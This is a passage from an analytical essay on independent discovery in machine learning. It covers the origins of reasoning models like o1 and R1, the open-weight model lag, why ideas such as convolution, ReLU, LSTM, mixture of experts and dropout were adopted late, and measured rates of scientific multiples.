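But both groups worked after o1's release, so they knew that the idea worked. OpenAI had not published the details, but it had revealed that the method was reinforcement learning and that long reasoning improved results. Without o1, a laboratory that tried the method on a 7-billion-parameter model and saw no improvement, as DeepSeek did, could reasonably have concluded that the idea was bad. Knowing about o1 gave it good reason to blame the model's size and try again. Hinton, by contrast, had no working example when he nearly gave up on backpropagation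 after disappointing trials.

OpenAI's announcement also helps to explain why the two groups finished at about the same time, so their close dates are little evidence that the idea became ripe for discovery in January 2025.

Some evidence suggests that DeepSeek worked out the method for itself. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek researchers published GRPO, which they used to train a model on maths problems. Guo and colleagues also report that they tried tree search and process reward models early in the project and got little from them. Many outsiders thought o1 used one or both, partly because OpenAI researchers had published work on grading individual steps. If somebody had told the DeepSeek team how o1 was trained, the team would have had less reason to try either.

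An ability can also pass from one company to another through a model's outputs. DeepSeek writes that V3's training data included many web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, but says it did not add them on purpose. The data ended in July 2024, before o1's release, so these answers presumably came from older models. To rule out any effect of o1's text, Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model that Alibaba had released in August 2024. After this training, the model scored 22.3 percent on AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own tuned version.

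DeepSeek's experiment shows that a model can learn to reason without training on anything from o1, but not that the researchers would have tried this if they hadn't known about o1. The paper doesn't make clear whether DeepSeek ran the experiment before OpenAI announced o1, or ran it afterward on a base model from before the announcement. If DeepSeek ran it in August 2024, the relevant pair of independent discoverers would be OpenAI and DeepSeek. Hints can also spread through employees who change jobs and remarks at conferences, which don't appear in a paper's references.

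R1 and k1.5 are best described as independent solutions to a problem that OpenAI had shown to be solvable. Each model puts an upper limit on how long the field would have waited if the other's lab had not existed, but neither shows how long it would have waited without OpenAI. STaR, GRPO and Tulu 3 make it likely that another group would have solved the problem within a year or two, but no group is known to have built a comparable model without knowing about o1.

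### How long a secret method stays exclusive

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, provide a rough measure of how quickly rivals match a company that keeps its methods secret. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a general index.

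By this measure R1 was 130 days behind at its release, exactly the time since the o1 preview came out. Later gaps are similar. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November and 93 days behind by December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity. The estimates depend heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight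 to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the longer figure is probably more accurate.

How long open models took to match even a single closed model depends on the index. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind closed models at its release in July 2024, and OpenAI had released GPT-4o 71 days earlier. SemiAnalysis, which averages four tests, finds that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek-V3 in December, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

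A lag in scores also doesn't measure how long a method stayed secret. A rival may know the method and still score lower for lack of compute, or score well without knowing it by training on a closed model's answers. Training on another model's answers was more effective than reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's experiments, where a 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0 percent on AIME after its own reinforcement learning and 72.6 percent after training on R1's output instead. Reinforcement learning on checked answers was no longer a secret once DeepSeek and Moonshot had published, so the lags of 2026 mostly reflect other advantages.

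For o1 itself, the index probably overstates how long rivals needed. DeepSeek put a preview of R1 online in November 2024, and about a week later Alibaba released the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that scored 50 percent on AIME. Both came out ten or eleven weeks after the o1 preview. But all these counts start on the day OpenAI showed the model to the public. OpenAI had the method for some time before that, when nobody outside the company had proof that it could work.

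## When ideas became possible, when they were found and when they were used

OpenAI's rivals matched its reasoning models within months of seeing them. But several older ideas, including convolutional networks, rectified linear units, LSTM and mixture of experts, took more than a decade after their discovery to come into wide use, for different reasons. With dropout, the delay seems to have come before the discovery. Researchers could have found it in the 1980s, but it appeared in 2012 and then spread almost immediately.

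### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network detects the same small pattern anywhere in an image by sliding a filter, a small table of weights, across it. At each position, the network computes the weighted sum of the pixels under the filter. On a row of pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, the filter (−1, 1) gives 0, 1, 0, −1, where the nonzero values mark the beginning and end of the bright patch.

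Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked for the Japanese broadcaster NHK, published this layout in 1979 and called it the Neocognitron. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), he was inspired by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual cortex. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) describes his design as very similar to modern networks, except that he trained it with local rules that used no labelled answers.

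Backpropagation became widely known in 1986, and researchers combined it with convolution almost at once. Schmidhuber (2021), in an essay titled *2011*, credits Alex Waibel with doing so for speech in 1987. In a later post, reproduced in OKX's *Trendaavat aiheet*, he also credits Wei Zhang and colleagues, who used the combination to read characters in 1988. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, applied it to postcodes from real American mail. They compare their network to the Neocognitron and credit the idea of sharing weights between positions to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, so they were building on published ideas.

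Sharing weights greatly reduces the number a network has to learn. In its first layer, the network applied a single filter of 26 weights at 576 positions. Connecting each position separately to every input would have taken about 450,000 weights. The whole network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 separate weights. It got 3.4 percent of the test digits wrong after about three days of training on a workstation. At six operations per connection, 30 passes through 9,840 digits come to about 1.7 × 10¹¹ operations.

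At 100,000 operations a second, the large 1960s machine assumed in the backpropagation estimates would have needed 20 days for this experiment. According to Schmidhuber's post, compute cost a hundred times as much in 1979 as in 1989, so the experiment would have been expensive for Fukushima, but not impossible. The missing method was backpropagation, which Linnainmaa had described nine years earlier.

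Convolutional networks quickly found a niche in reading cheques. In 1998, *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, by LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, reported a commercial system that read several million a day. Most computer-vision researchers took little interest until 2012, when *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, described a network with 60 million weights, now called AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photographs. AlexNet needed roughly 700 million multiplications per image, and training went through the images about 90 times. Training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations in total, three million times as many as for LeCun's digit reader. The late-1990s workstation of the earlier estimates would have needed some 150 years to do this, while two graphics cards did it in less than a week.

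Hardware and data had both changed, and their effects are hard to separate. Dan Cireșan, in Schmidhuber's group, had a convolutional network running on graphics cards by February 2011, with a sixtyfold speedup. It won four image contests before AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, and in one it misread 0.56 percent of traffic signs, compared with 1.16 percent for people. Schmidhuber concludes that speed was the only thing that really mattered. He is probably right about contests with modest datasets, but a network of AlexNet's size also needed far more labelled pictures than anyone had in the 1990s.

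### Rectified linear units

A rectified linear unit outputs its summed input if that is positive, and zero otherwise:

*f*(*s*) = max(0, *s*).

Alston Householder used the rectified linear function in 1941, in a mathematical model of nerve fibres, and Kunihiko Fukushima used it in 1969, in a network with hand-designed filters. It helps in backpropagation because its slope is exactly 1 for any positive input, so active units do not shrink the error signal as units with S-shaped functions do.

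Using the rectified linear function did not require faster computers, since it takes less computation than an S-shaped curve. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter in the textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, suggests that S-shaped units replaced it in the 1980s because they may do better in very small networks. By the early 2000s researchers also avoided functions with a kink, out of what the chapter calls a "somewhat superstitious belief". The kink does no harm in practice, because the program can use 0 or 1 as the slope there.

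Limited compute partly explains why rectified units were adopted late, because their benefit was hard to see in small networks. When Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit reader in 2022, switching to rectified units made no substantial difference by itself. Opinion also mattered, because researchers in the 1990s could have run the test that Kevin Jarrett and colleagues ran in 2009. That test found that rectification improved a recognition system more than any other design choice they tried, and that on small datasets it mattered even more than training the hidden layers.

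The field also had a tolerable substitute in tanh, an S-shaped curve centred on zero, which LeCun's group used in 1989. The 2026 revision of *Deep Learning using Rectified Linear Units (ReLU)* (Agarap, 2018) compares the functions over ten runs each. Deep image networks with the ordinary S-shaped function did no better than chance. Those with tanh trained reliably, but those with rectified units classified more accurately.

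### LSTM

LSTM, the recurrent network whose memory cell later inspired Highway Networks, first appeared in a 1995 technical report and then failed peer review. In 1996, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems* examined several standard test problems that earlier papers had used to promote their methods. It showed that guessing weights at random solved these problems faster than those methods did, and that LSTM could solve a harder one. So there was evidence that LSTM worked, though only on artificial tasks, before the well-known journal paper of 1997.

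Two companion ideas were still missing. The 1997 cell could only add to its contents, which pile up when the input never ends. In 1999 Felix Gers and colleagues added a forget gate *f*ₜ, a number between 0 and 1 that lets the network clear the cell:

*c*ₜ = *f*ₜ*c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ*g*ₜ.

In 2006 Alex Graves and colleagues published connectionist temporal classification, a method for training a network on speech or handwriting when nobody has marked where each letter falls. It adds up the probabilities of all the ways to spread the text over the input. Over three time steps, for example, "ab" can appear as aab, abb, –ab, a–b or ab–, where the dash is a blank.

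With both additions, LSTM won three handwriting contests in 2009. Google used it for speech recognition on Android phones in 2015 and for translation a year later. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, writes that his group's language results of the early 2000s "took a while to sink in", and that compute had to become 1,000 times cheaper before translation worked. He mentions that its cost fell tenfold in five years during the 1990s. At that rate, a thousandfold fall takes 15 years, roughly the length of the wait. He also describes public grants that kept the work going when few people were interested in neural networks, so fashion, missing ideas and expensive compute all contributed to the delay.

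### Mixture of experts

A mixture of experts contains several separate networks, the experts, and a small gating network that decides how much each one contributes:

output = Σ *g*ᵢ(*x*)*E*ᵢ(*x*).

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the mixture of experts in 1991 so that different experts would learn different parts of a task. Every expert still ran on every input, so the method did not reduce computation.

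In January 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published a version of the mixture of experts that did save computing. Their gating network chose a few experts, sometimes from thousands, and set the other experts' weights *g*ᵢ to zero so that the program could skip them. This allowed models of up to 137 billion parameters. But each expert received too few examples to use a graphics card efficiently. If each example goes to 4 of 256 experts, for instance, a batch of 1,024 examples gives each expert only about 16. Shazeer and colleagues combined examples from many machines to make the batches larger, and penalized the gating network for choosing the same experts too often.

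Large language models began using the method in the 2020s. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Training with all of them would have taken about 18 times as many operations.

The main change was in what people needed. A network in 1991 was small enough to run in full, so skipping most of it would have gained little. Whether mixture of experts waited thirty years depends on how the idea is described. As a division of labour between networks, it dates from 1991, but as a way to enlarge a model without running all of it on each input, it belongs to the 2010s and was adopted within a few years.

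### Dropout

Dropout prevents overfitting, which is when a network memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. For each training example, the program switches off a random half of the hidden units. If a unit outputs 3 and the weight to the next unit is 2, the unit contributes 6 or 0 during training, with equal probability. After training, the program keeps every unit on and halves the weights, so the unit contributes 3, the average of the two. Hinton and four colleagues in Toronto published the method in July 2012, and AlexNet used it the same year.

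The proposed forerunner of dropout is Stephen Hanson's stochastic delta rule of 1990. Schmidhuber calls dropout a variant of it and complains that the AlexNet paper does not cite Hanson. Hanson's rule draws every weight at random from a bell curve, and training adjusts the curve's centre and width. Dropout also makes weights random. A weight of 2, for example, becomes 2 or 0 with equal probability, which gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. On this basis, Hanson and Noah Frazier-Logue argued in 2018 that dropout is a special case of the older rule.

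Hanson's rule and dropout are similar only when described broadly. Hanson's rule varies each weight separately, while dropout removes all of a unit's outgoing connections together. This prevents other units from learning to rely on that unit, which is why the Toronto group expected dropout to work. The denoising autoencoder of 2008, which blanks out random parts of its input during training, may be closer to dropout in this respect. If Hanson's rule counts as dropout, the idea was discovered promptly but took 22 years to be adopted; otherwise, it was discovered late.

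Slow hardware would not easily explain late discovery. Karpathy's 2022 reconstruction of the 1989 digit reader used substitute digits because the original dataset is lost. He updated the training method and added shifted copies of the digits, which left an error of 2.19 percent. He then added dropout, changed to rectified units and trained for longer, and the error fell to 1.59 percent. The whole procedure would have taken about 12 days on the 1989 workstation, almost four times as long as the original training.

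Slow computers may still have made people less likely to try dropout. Le Cun and colleagues limited overfitting by using as few free weights as they could, and reached their final design by cutting a larger network down to a quarter of its weights. A smaller network also runs faster. Dropout instead adds noise to a network that is larger than necessary, which looks wasteful to someone short of computing time.

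### The dates side by side

The feasible dates in the table are estimates, for the reasons given above.

| Idea | Feasible | Discovered | In wide use | What changed before wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | about 1979, at high cost | 1979 (layout), 1987–89 (with backpropagation) | from 2012 | graphics cards, large datasets |
| Rectified linear unit | by the 1960s | 1969 or earlier | from about 2010 | larger networks, opinion |
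| LSTM | late 1980s | 1995–97 | from 2009 | forget gate, new training method, compute |
| Mixture of experts | late 1980s | 1991 (all experts run), 2010s (most skipped) | 2020s | models too large to run in full |
| Dropout | by 1989 | 1990 or 2012 | from 2012 | larger networks, if the 1990 date is right |

Four of the five ideas began to be widely used between 2009 and 2012, although their discoveries were spread over decades. AlexNet, for example, combined convolution, rectified units and dropout. Dating ideas by their first famous appearance would therefore exaggerate how much was invented around 2012.

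The idea of rectified units was already about forty years old when three papers promoted it. Jarrett and colleagues did so in 2009, Vinod Nair and Hinton in 2010, and Xavier Glorot and colleagues in 2011. Nair and Hinton derived their version as an approximation to many copies of an on-off unit, so they may well have rediscovered it. The papers look like a multiple discovery, but their timing doesn't show how soon the idea could have been found.

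This mistake makes the input view look stronger. In these cases, better chips mostly made old ideas useful. But a chart of adoption dates against the price of compute would show a close relationship, and a forecaster might infer that the next generation of chips will bring new ideas on schedule. If the stock of unused old ideas ran out, adoption would slow down, and the forecaster could not have predicted this from the chart.

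### Whether an untested idea is a discovery

A defender of the input view can reply that a method is not fully discovered until someone shows that it works, which takes compute. akmaier similarly argues, about Schmidhuber's 1991 technical reports, that having an idea is not the same as making it work at scale. This argument has some merit, because most proposals fail and a reader in 1991 could not have known which would matter.

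Dating a discovery is difficult because it requires choosing a standard of proof. LeCun's network read real postcodes in 1989, and LSTM solved artificial problems in 1996. If those demonstrations count, both ideas were fully discovered long before they were widely used. Requiring a win on something like ImageNet would make the discovery date the same as the adoption date, and compute would then explain it almost by definition.

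A reasonable compromise is to date an idea from when it became possible to run the smallest experiment that would have persuaded a competent sceptic. For dropout, that experiment would probably have taken 12 days on a 1989 workstation. Very deep image networks needed graphics cards and ImageNet, and step-by-step prompting needed a model the size of GPT-3. By this standard, compute did set the date for some ideas, but the size of the necessary experiment has to be worked out separately for each.

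### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) offers a general explanation for long delays. She says an idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her earliest example is Charles Babbage's analytical engine of 1837, a programmable computer he never built, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. Engineers had to rediscover several of its principles a century later.

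Her main example is deep learning. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor spends much of its time waiting when it does this, because it fetches data from memory through a single channel. Graphics cards do many simple multiplications at once. Manufacturers had developed them for games and film, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. Hooker compares a 2012 Google experiment that used 16,000 processor cores with one a year later that did the same task with two cores and four graphics cards.

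By a rough estimate, this luck saved about nine years. Cireșan's graphics cards gave a sixtyfold speedup, and ordinary processors would have needed that long to catch up if they became ten times cheaper every five years. Without computer games, somebody might have built special chips sooner, but Hooker describes several such attempts in the 1980s and 1990s that failed for lack of a consumer market. A forecaster in 1995 who extrapolated the price of computing would have missed the speedup from graphics cards, because the kind of computing mattered as well as the amount.

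Software can have the same effect. Hooker argues that Lisp and Prolog, the standard languages of AI research until the mid-1990s, suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to program. This obstacle was smaller than the hardware one, since Léon Bottou and LeCun wrote their own neural-network simulator in Lisp in the late 1980s.

Showing that a better idea lost is much harder. Hooker cites capsule networks, a 2017 design for recognizing objects from different angles, which run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips specialized for large multiplications. That may be why few people use them, or they may just be worse. She concedes that such counterfactuals are hard to test. Deep learning is a convincing case only because it eventually succeeded after losing at first. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry that chips built for Transformers could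 hold back text diffusion, which generates text by repeatedly refining a whole passage.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also influence hardware. If they write algorithms for a new kind of chip before it is widely available, they help create the market that pays for it. This is more realistic for a large company than for a student. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop.

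The argument is a reason not to assume that successful ideas were inevitable. The Transformer looks like the natural next step partly because its large matrix multiplications run well on graphics cards. Ideas that needed hardware nobody built attracted few researchers, so they had few chances to be discovered independently more than once. Lists of famous discoveries leave these ideas out, which makes ideas appear to follow compute more closely than they do.

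### The search for forerunners

Fame also changes the recorded dates of discoveries. After Hinton and John Hopfield won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, Durham University's *Japanese scientists were pioneers of AI yet they're being written out* (2024) pointed out that Shun'ichi Amari had published a learning rule in 1972 that was mathematically equivalent to Hopfield's 1982 memory network. The article describes the Japanese and North American groups as working independently. Few people would have looked for Amari's paper if Hopfield's had stayed obscure.

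People search hardest for forerunners of the most successful ideas, and those who search often have their own claim to credit. They also have a reason to describe the idea broadly, as with Hanson's rule, because more earlier work fits a broader description. So famous ideas may seem to have been rediscovered more often than ordinary ones, even if they were not.

Credit for an idea can also shift to a later paper. Agarap revised his 2018 paper in April 2026, partly because recent papers had been naming it as the origin of the rectified linear unit. Fukushima had introduced the unit almost fifty years before Agarap's paper, so dating the discovery by those citations would place it decades too late.

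Bibliometricians use the term "sleeping beauty" for a paper that attracts little notice for years and then becomes influential, such as Fukushima's 1969 paper. We only recognize these papers after somebody revives the idea. An equally good idea from 1969 that still needs the right machine or one more companion idea isn't on any list of them, so the known delays leave out the longest ones.

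## How often independent discovery happens

Most of the cases so far involve famous ideas. To measure how common independent discovery is among ideas in general, researchers have to count how many projects, papers or patents in a whole population had a second discoverer. They have done this for several sciences and for patents, and found rates from 0.02 percent to about 6 percent. The attempts for machine learning are recent and much less reliable.

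### Surveys, proteins and patents

In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed American scientists, and more than 60 percent said that someone else had published a discovery of theirs first at least once in their careers (*Competition in Science*, 1974). Only 1.2 percent said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy assumes that the average respondent was halfway through a project, which gives a risk of about 2.5 percent per project.

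The best data come from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to upload each structure to a public database, which keeps it confidential until publication, usually two to six months later. If a team uploads its structure before a rival's becomes public, it must have finished without seeing the rival's. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving just under 5 percent of all structures. The chance that a rival would get ahead of a finished project before its release was 2.9 percent. Structural biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein guessed 27 percent on average.

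Hill and Stein's 2.9 percent excludes near-ties and teams that were still working when the rival's structure appeared. Among the races with known experiment dates, 1,778 teams lost while still working and 979 lost after uploading their structures. Teams that lost early and gave up do not appear in the data.

Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, presented a way to find simultaneous discoveries automatically, by searching for pairs of papers that later authors regularly cite together inside the same parentheses. Bikard recounts in INSEAD Knowledge that critics attacked the 1922 list of multiples as vague, a problem that a mechanical rule avoids. The method found 10,927 pairs among some 29 million biomedical papers in PubMed. In a similar set of 10,641 pairs, Shu and Pan (2023), in *The survival of scientific stylization*, report that about a tenth had appeared back to back in a journal, which is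 how editors share credit between discoverers. The method misses any pair in which one team gave up or was rarely cited.

To estimate how often independent discovery happens in patents, Clancy uses disputes over who invented something first. Until 2013 American law favoured the first inventor over the first applicant, so the patent office had to rule when two applicants claimed the same invention. It issued 1,329 such decisions between 1998 and 2014, while inventors filed more than six million successful applications.

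| Population | What counts as a second discovery | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American scientists' projects, 1966 | a rival publishes first | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | a rival releases first, after the work is finished | 2.9% |
| New terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–11 | two papers introduce the term in the same year | 5.6% |
| PubMed papers | later authors regularly cite the two together | under 0.1% |
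| US patents, 1998–2014 | the patent office rules on competing claims | 0.02% |

Much of the spread probably comes from differing definitions. Patent claims are worded narrowly, so two inventors with the same general idea may not file conflicting claims. Clancy uses a different record, the patents that examiners cite when they reject later applications, and estimates that other people reinvent up to 8 percent of patented inventions within a decade, though some of them may have copied. The figure for evolutionary medicine is probably too high, because the same authors sometimes wrote both papers.

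### From a rate to a delay

These figures say how often two groups overlap. A forecaster wants the counterfactual delay, and for that Clancy treats the risk of losing to a rival as a discovery rate, the chance per year that somebody else finds the idea. If the rate is *p* and stays constant, the chance that nobody has found the idea after *t* years is

(1 − *p*)ᵗ.

| Discovery rate per year | Still unfound after 20 years | Years until the odds of discovery are even |
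|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 34 |
| 3% | 54% | 23 |
| 10% | 12% | 7 |

At a rate of 2 to 3 percent, an idea that its discoverer abandons is more likely than not to go two decades without being rediscovered. If the rate is right, this is a serious problem for the input view.

The result depends heavily on how long a project is at risk of being scooped. Clancy assumes one year between having an idea and publishing it. If the work takes two years, the same 2 to 3 percent implies a lower yearly rate, and the chance that nobody else finds the idea for 20 years rises to between 74 and 82 percent. But Hill and Stein's 2.9 percent covers only the two to six months between upload and release. That implies a yearly rate of 6 to 16 percent, which gives a structure only a 3 to 31 percent chance of staying unfound for 20 years. So the most careful measurement in the table supports much shorter delays than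 Clancy's headline figure.

This correction may go too far, because the rate is unlikely to be constant. Several teams may start work on a protein when a new technique makes it feasible. If they all fail or give up, the chance of success ten years later could be much lower.

The rate also varies between ideas. Suppose that nine ideas in ten are ordinary, with a 1 percent chance of being found each year, and the tenth is contested, with an 18 percent chance. The average is 2.7 percent, and if that applied to every idea, 58 percent would still be unfound after 20 years. The actual share would be 74 percent. That includes 82 percent of the ordinary ideas but only 2 percent of the contested ones, so an average rate can be badly wrong for both groups.

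### Ideas that look important in advance

Researchers tend to compete over ideas whose value they can see before they start. In a companion study that Clancy describes, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations a protein's structure would bring, using only what scientists knew beforehand, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. Proteins with more predicted citations attracted more teams, and the most popular group of similar proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein explain this with a model in which scientists choose their projects. In the model, the projects with the most potential attract the most entrants, even though each entrant is then more likely to lose.

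Structures involved in a race received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. In a subsample built around papers in *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, the risk of losing to a rival was 8.1 percent, compared with 2.9 percent overall. Hagstrom also found that frequently cited scientists were more likely to have been beaten to a discovery.

Clancy concludes that the main ideas of science, unlike the details, have plenty of backup discoverers. The 10 percent rate for important ideas is an assumption, although it falls within the range that the protein data imply. The conclusion also applies only to ideas that look important in advance. An idea that looks unpromising at first but later proves important may have hardly anyone working on it, so losing its discoverer could delay it by decades.

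Some ideas in machine learning are much more obviously worth pursuing than others. After OpenAI released o1, every large laboratory could see that training models to reason was worth the money, whereas in the early 1970s Werbos could hardly persuade anyone that backpropagation was worth a doctorate. Many cases lie in between, because people could see the goal but not the solution. By 2015 it was obvious that a way to train deeper networks would be valuable, but nobody could have listed adding a layer's input back to its output as an open problem. A protein is a better-defined target, so rates of independent discovery from structural biology may be too high for ideas in machine learning, even important ones.

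### Communities cut off from each other

Researchers normally stop searching for an idea once it is published, so it is hard to observe how often others would eventually have discovered it independently. Wars and closed borders allow a rough estimate, because two communities can then work on the same subjects without reading each other's results.

Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger of science during the First World War. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's work fell by 85 percent. The titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike every year until the war ended, and did not fully converge afterwards. This suggests that having the right training is not enough for separate groups to arrive at the same ideas, although a war also changes what governments want scientists to study.

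Soviet and American mathematicians were partly separated for decades. Borjas and Doran, also cited by Clancy, describe how Andrei Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that included Vladimir Arnold. In the fields where that school was strong, American mathematicians did much less than the size of their community would suggest. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis said he had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems.

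This partly supports the individual view, because the Americans were well trained and numerous but lacked Kolmogorov and Arnold. But it doesn't show that Americans missed the most important results. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American mathematicians cited Soviet papers more, but their total output and the citations it received changed little. The most important ideas may have reached the West earlier, or Americans may have found them independently. Clancy suggests testing this directly by taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and counting how many have an American counterpart.

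### Searching for twins in physics

Counting twins in a large field requires an automatic method. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, built one from citations. Their program starts at a paper, jumps at random to one of the papers it cites, and continues in this way, many times over. From these walks it learns two lists of numbers for each paper. The past vector reflects the work the paper builds on, and the future vector reflects the later work that builds on it. Two papers that report the same discovery should have similar future vectors, because later authors use them in the same way. The similarity of two future vectors **f** and **g** is

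(**f** · **g**) / (|**f**| |**g**|),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

Among some 330,000 physics papers, Kim and colleagues found 18,417 pairs from the same year with closely matching future vectors. They checked the 80 papers in these pairs that had more than 300 citations. For 34 of them, or roughly two in five, the text or references acknowledged an independent discovery of the same thing. Another 30 reported discoveries that the same authors had spread over several papers. The two-in-five figure measures the method's accuracy on highly cited papers, not how often physicists make the same discovery.

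The study also shows how citations can hide independent discoveries of the same thing. An older measure, the disruption index, gives a paper a high score if later authors cite it without citing the work it built on. In November 1974 two teams announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, in the same issue of a journal, and each cited the other. Later authors usually cited both, so each paper looked like an extension of the other and scored in the bottom 1 percent. Without the mutual citations, both would have scored in the top 4 percent. Kim and colleagues looked at the ten Nobel Prize-winning papers on which the old measure and their own disagreed most. All ten reported discoveries that appeared in more than one paper, in some cases because the same authors had published twice.

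### The search in machine learning

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, applied this method to the 36,113 papers submitted to the ICLR conference from 2017 to 2025, including the rejected ones. Huang looked for pairs from the same year with a similarity of at least 0.9, then narrowed them down:

| Step | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Similarity of at least 0.9 | 483,809 |
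| No shared author | 482,850 |
| At least three citations each from other ICLR papers | 334 |
| Both papers in one of 113 topic groups | 162 |
| Both papers in the same topic group | 4 |

Most of the original pairs were noise, because two papers with hardly any citations can get nearly identical vectors by chance. One of the closest matches paired a method for representing networks with one for least-squares regression. Huang then checked the 162 remaining pairs against the citation record. A pair passed if neither paper cited the other and at least a fifth of the papers citing the less-cited one also cited the more-cited one. In all, 115 pairs passed.

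Huang concludes that simultaneous discovery is about ten times rarer in AI than in physics, and offers three possible explanations:

- Preprints spread ideas months before a conference deadline, so what would have been a parallel discovery becomes a paper that cites its predecessor.
- Topics change so quickly that one of two simultaneous papers becomes the accepted source before both reach the conference.
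- Papers often look alike because they aim at the same benchmark and build on the same earlier work, not because two groups had the same new idea.

The preprint explanation could mean that duplication is rarer, because researchers drop a project when they see somebody else has finished it. It could also mean that two groups had the same idea and the slower one added a citation before submitting. In that case, independent discovery is common but the method cannot detect it. The explanation about fast-changing topics is ambiguous in the same way. Huang does not test any of the three explanations.

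The known cases suggest that the method misses real twins. ICLR published both 2016 papers on smooth random choices, which make one pair, and all three 2022 papers on flow matching, which make three more. In every pair, at least one paper cites the other as concurrent work, so all four pairs should fail the citation check. Huang found only four same-topic pairs in nine years and names one of them, which is about robotics. The steps before the citation check therefore missed at least one of the four known pairs, which come from just two discoveries.

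Excluding papers that cite each other is a poor way to find twin discoveries, because one twin often cites the other. Kim and colleagues treated such citations as evidence of a true multiple, and their analysis of the J/ψ papers shows the problem with a measure that penalizes them. In Hill and Stein's protein races, where the timing establishes independence, 33 percent of the losing papers cite the winner. The share rises from under 14 percent when the two releases are less than a month apart to 64 percent when they are more than eight months apart. The share may well be higher in machine learning, where authors can revise a preprint at any time.

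The check also passes pairs that are not twins. At least 111 of the 115 pairs that passed were in different topic groups. Huang calls the robotics pair the first confirmed simultaneous discovery at ICLR, but judging by their titles, the two papers do not share a discovery. One is about learning which lengths matter when a robot fits objects together, and the other is a benchmark for safe manipulation with robot hands.

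Two other problems make the count hard to interpret. Requiring three ICLR citations removed more than 99.9 percent of the pairs, and a third of the papers belonged to no topic group. The vectors also depend on details of the training. When Huang generated fewer random walks and in a different order, the ranking of papers on a score based on these vectors had almost no relation to the original. A new run might well produce a different list of candidates.

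Kim and colleagues did not measure how common twins are in physics, so their study cannot show that twins are rarer in AI than in physics.

### Fourteen repeated inventions

Spiro (2026) gives a very different count in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, which compares the history of neural-network designs with biological evolution. Spiro lists 14 design features that different research groups invented independently three to five times. The list gives five inventions each for attention, normalization, gating, position codes and a method of learning by comparing examples. The biological counterpart is convergent evolution, in which unrelated animals develop similar organs, such as eyes.

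Spiro counts inventions as independent if different groups made them in different areas of application, and acknowledges that this is weaker than biological independence and that the counts are upper limits. A stricter rule, which also excludes shared authors, leaves four inventions of attention, in language, images, video and systems that combine several kinds of data. Even these may not be independent, because researchers in these areas attend the same conferences and read the same preprints, whereas unrelated animals can't copy each other's traits. Bringing attention from translation to video may take skill, but it is the transfer of an idea rather than a second discovery.

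The strict rule can also leave out the better evidence. Spiro's strict list has only one origin of attention for language, so it either counts the 2014 papers from Montreal and DeepMind as one or omits one of them. The list has four origins for normalization, but Jimmy Ba and colleagues presented layer normalization in 2016 as a modification of batch normalization, not as an independent discovery.

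Even if all 14 features were true multiples, we could not use them to calculate how often independent discovery happens, because Spiro does not report how many features only one group invented. Ogburn and Thomas's 1922 list has the same limitation.

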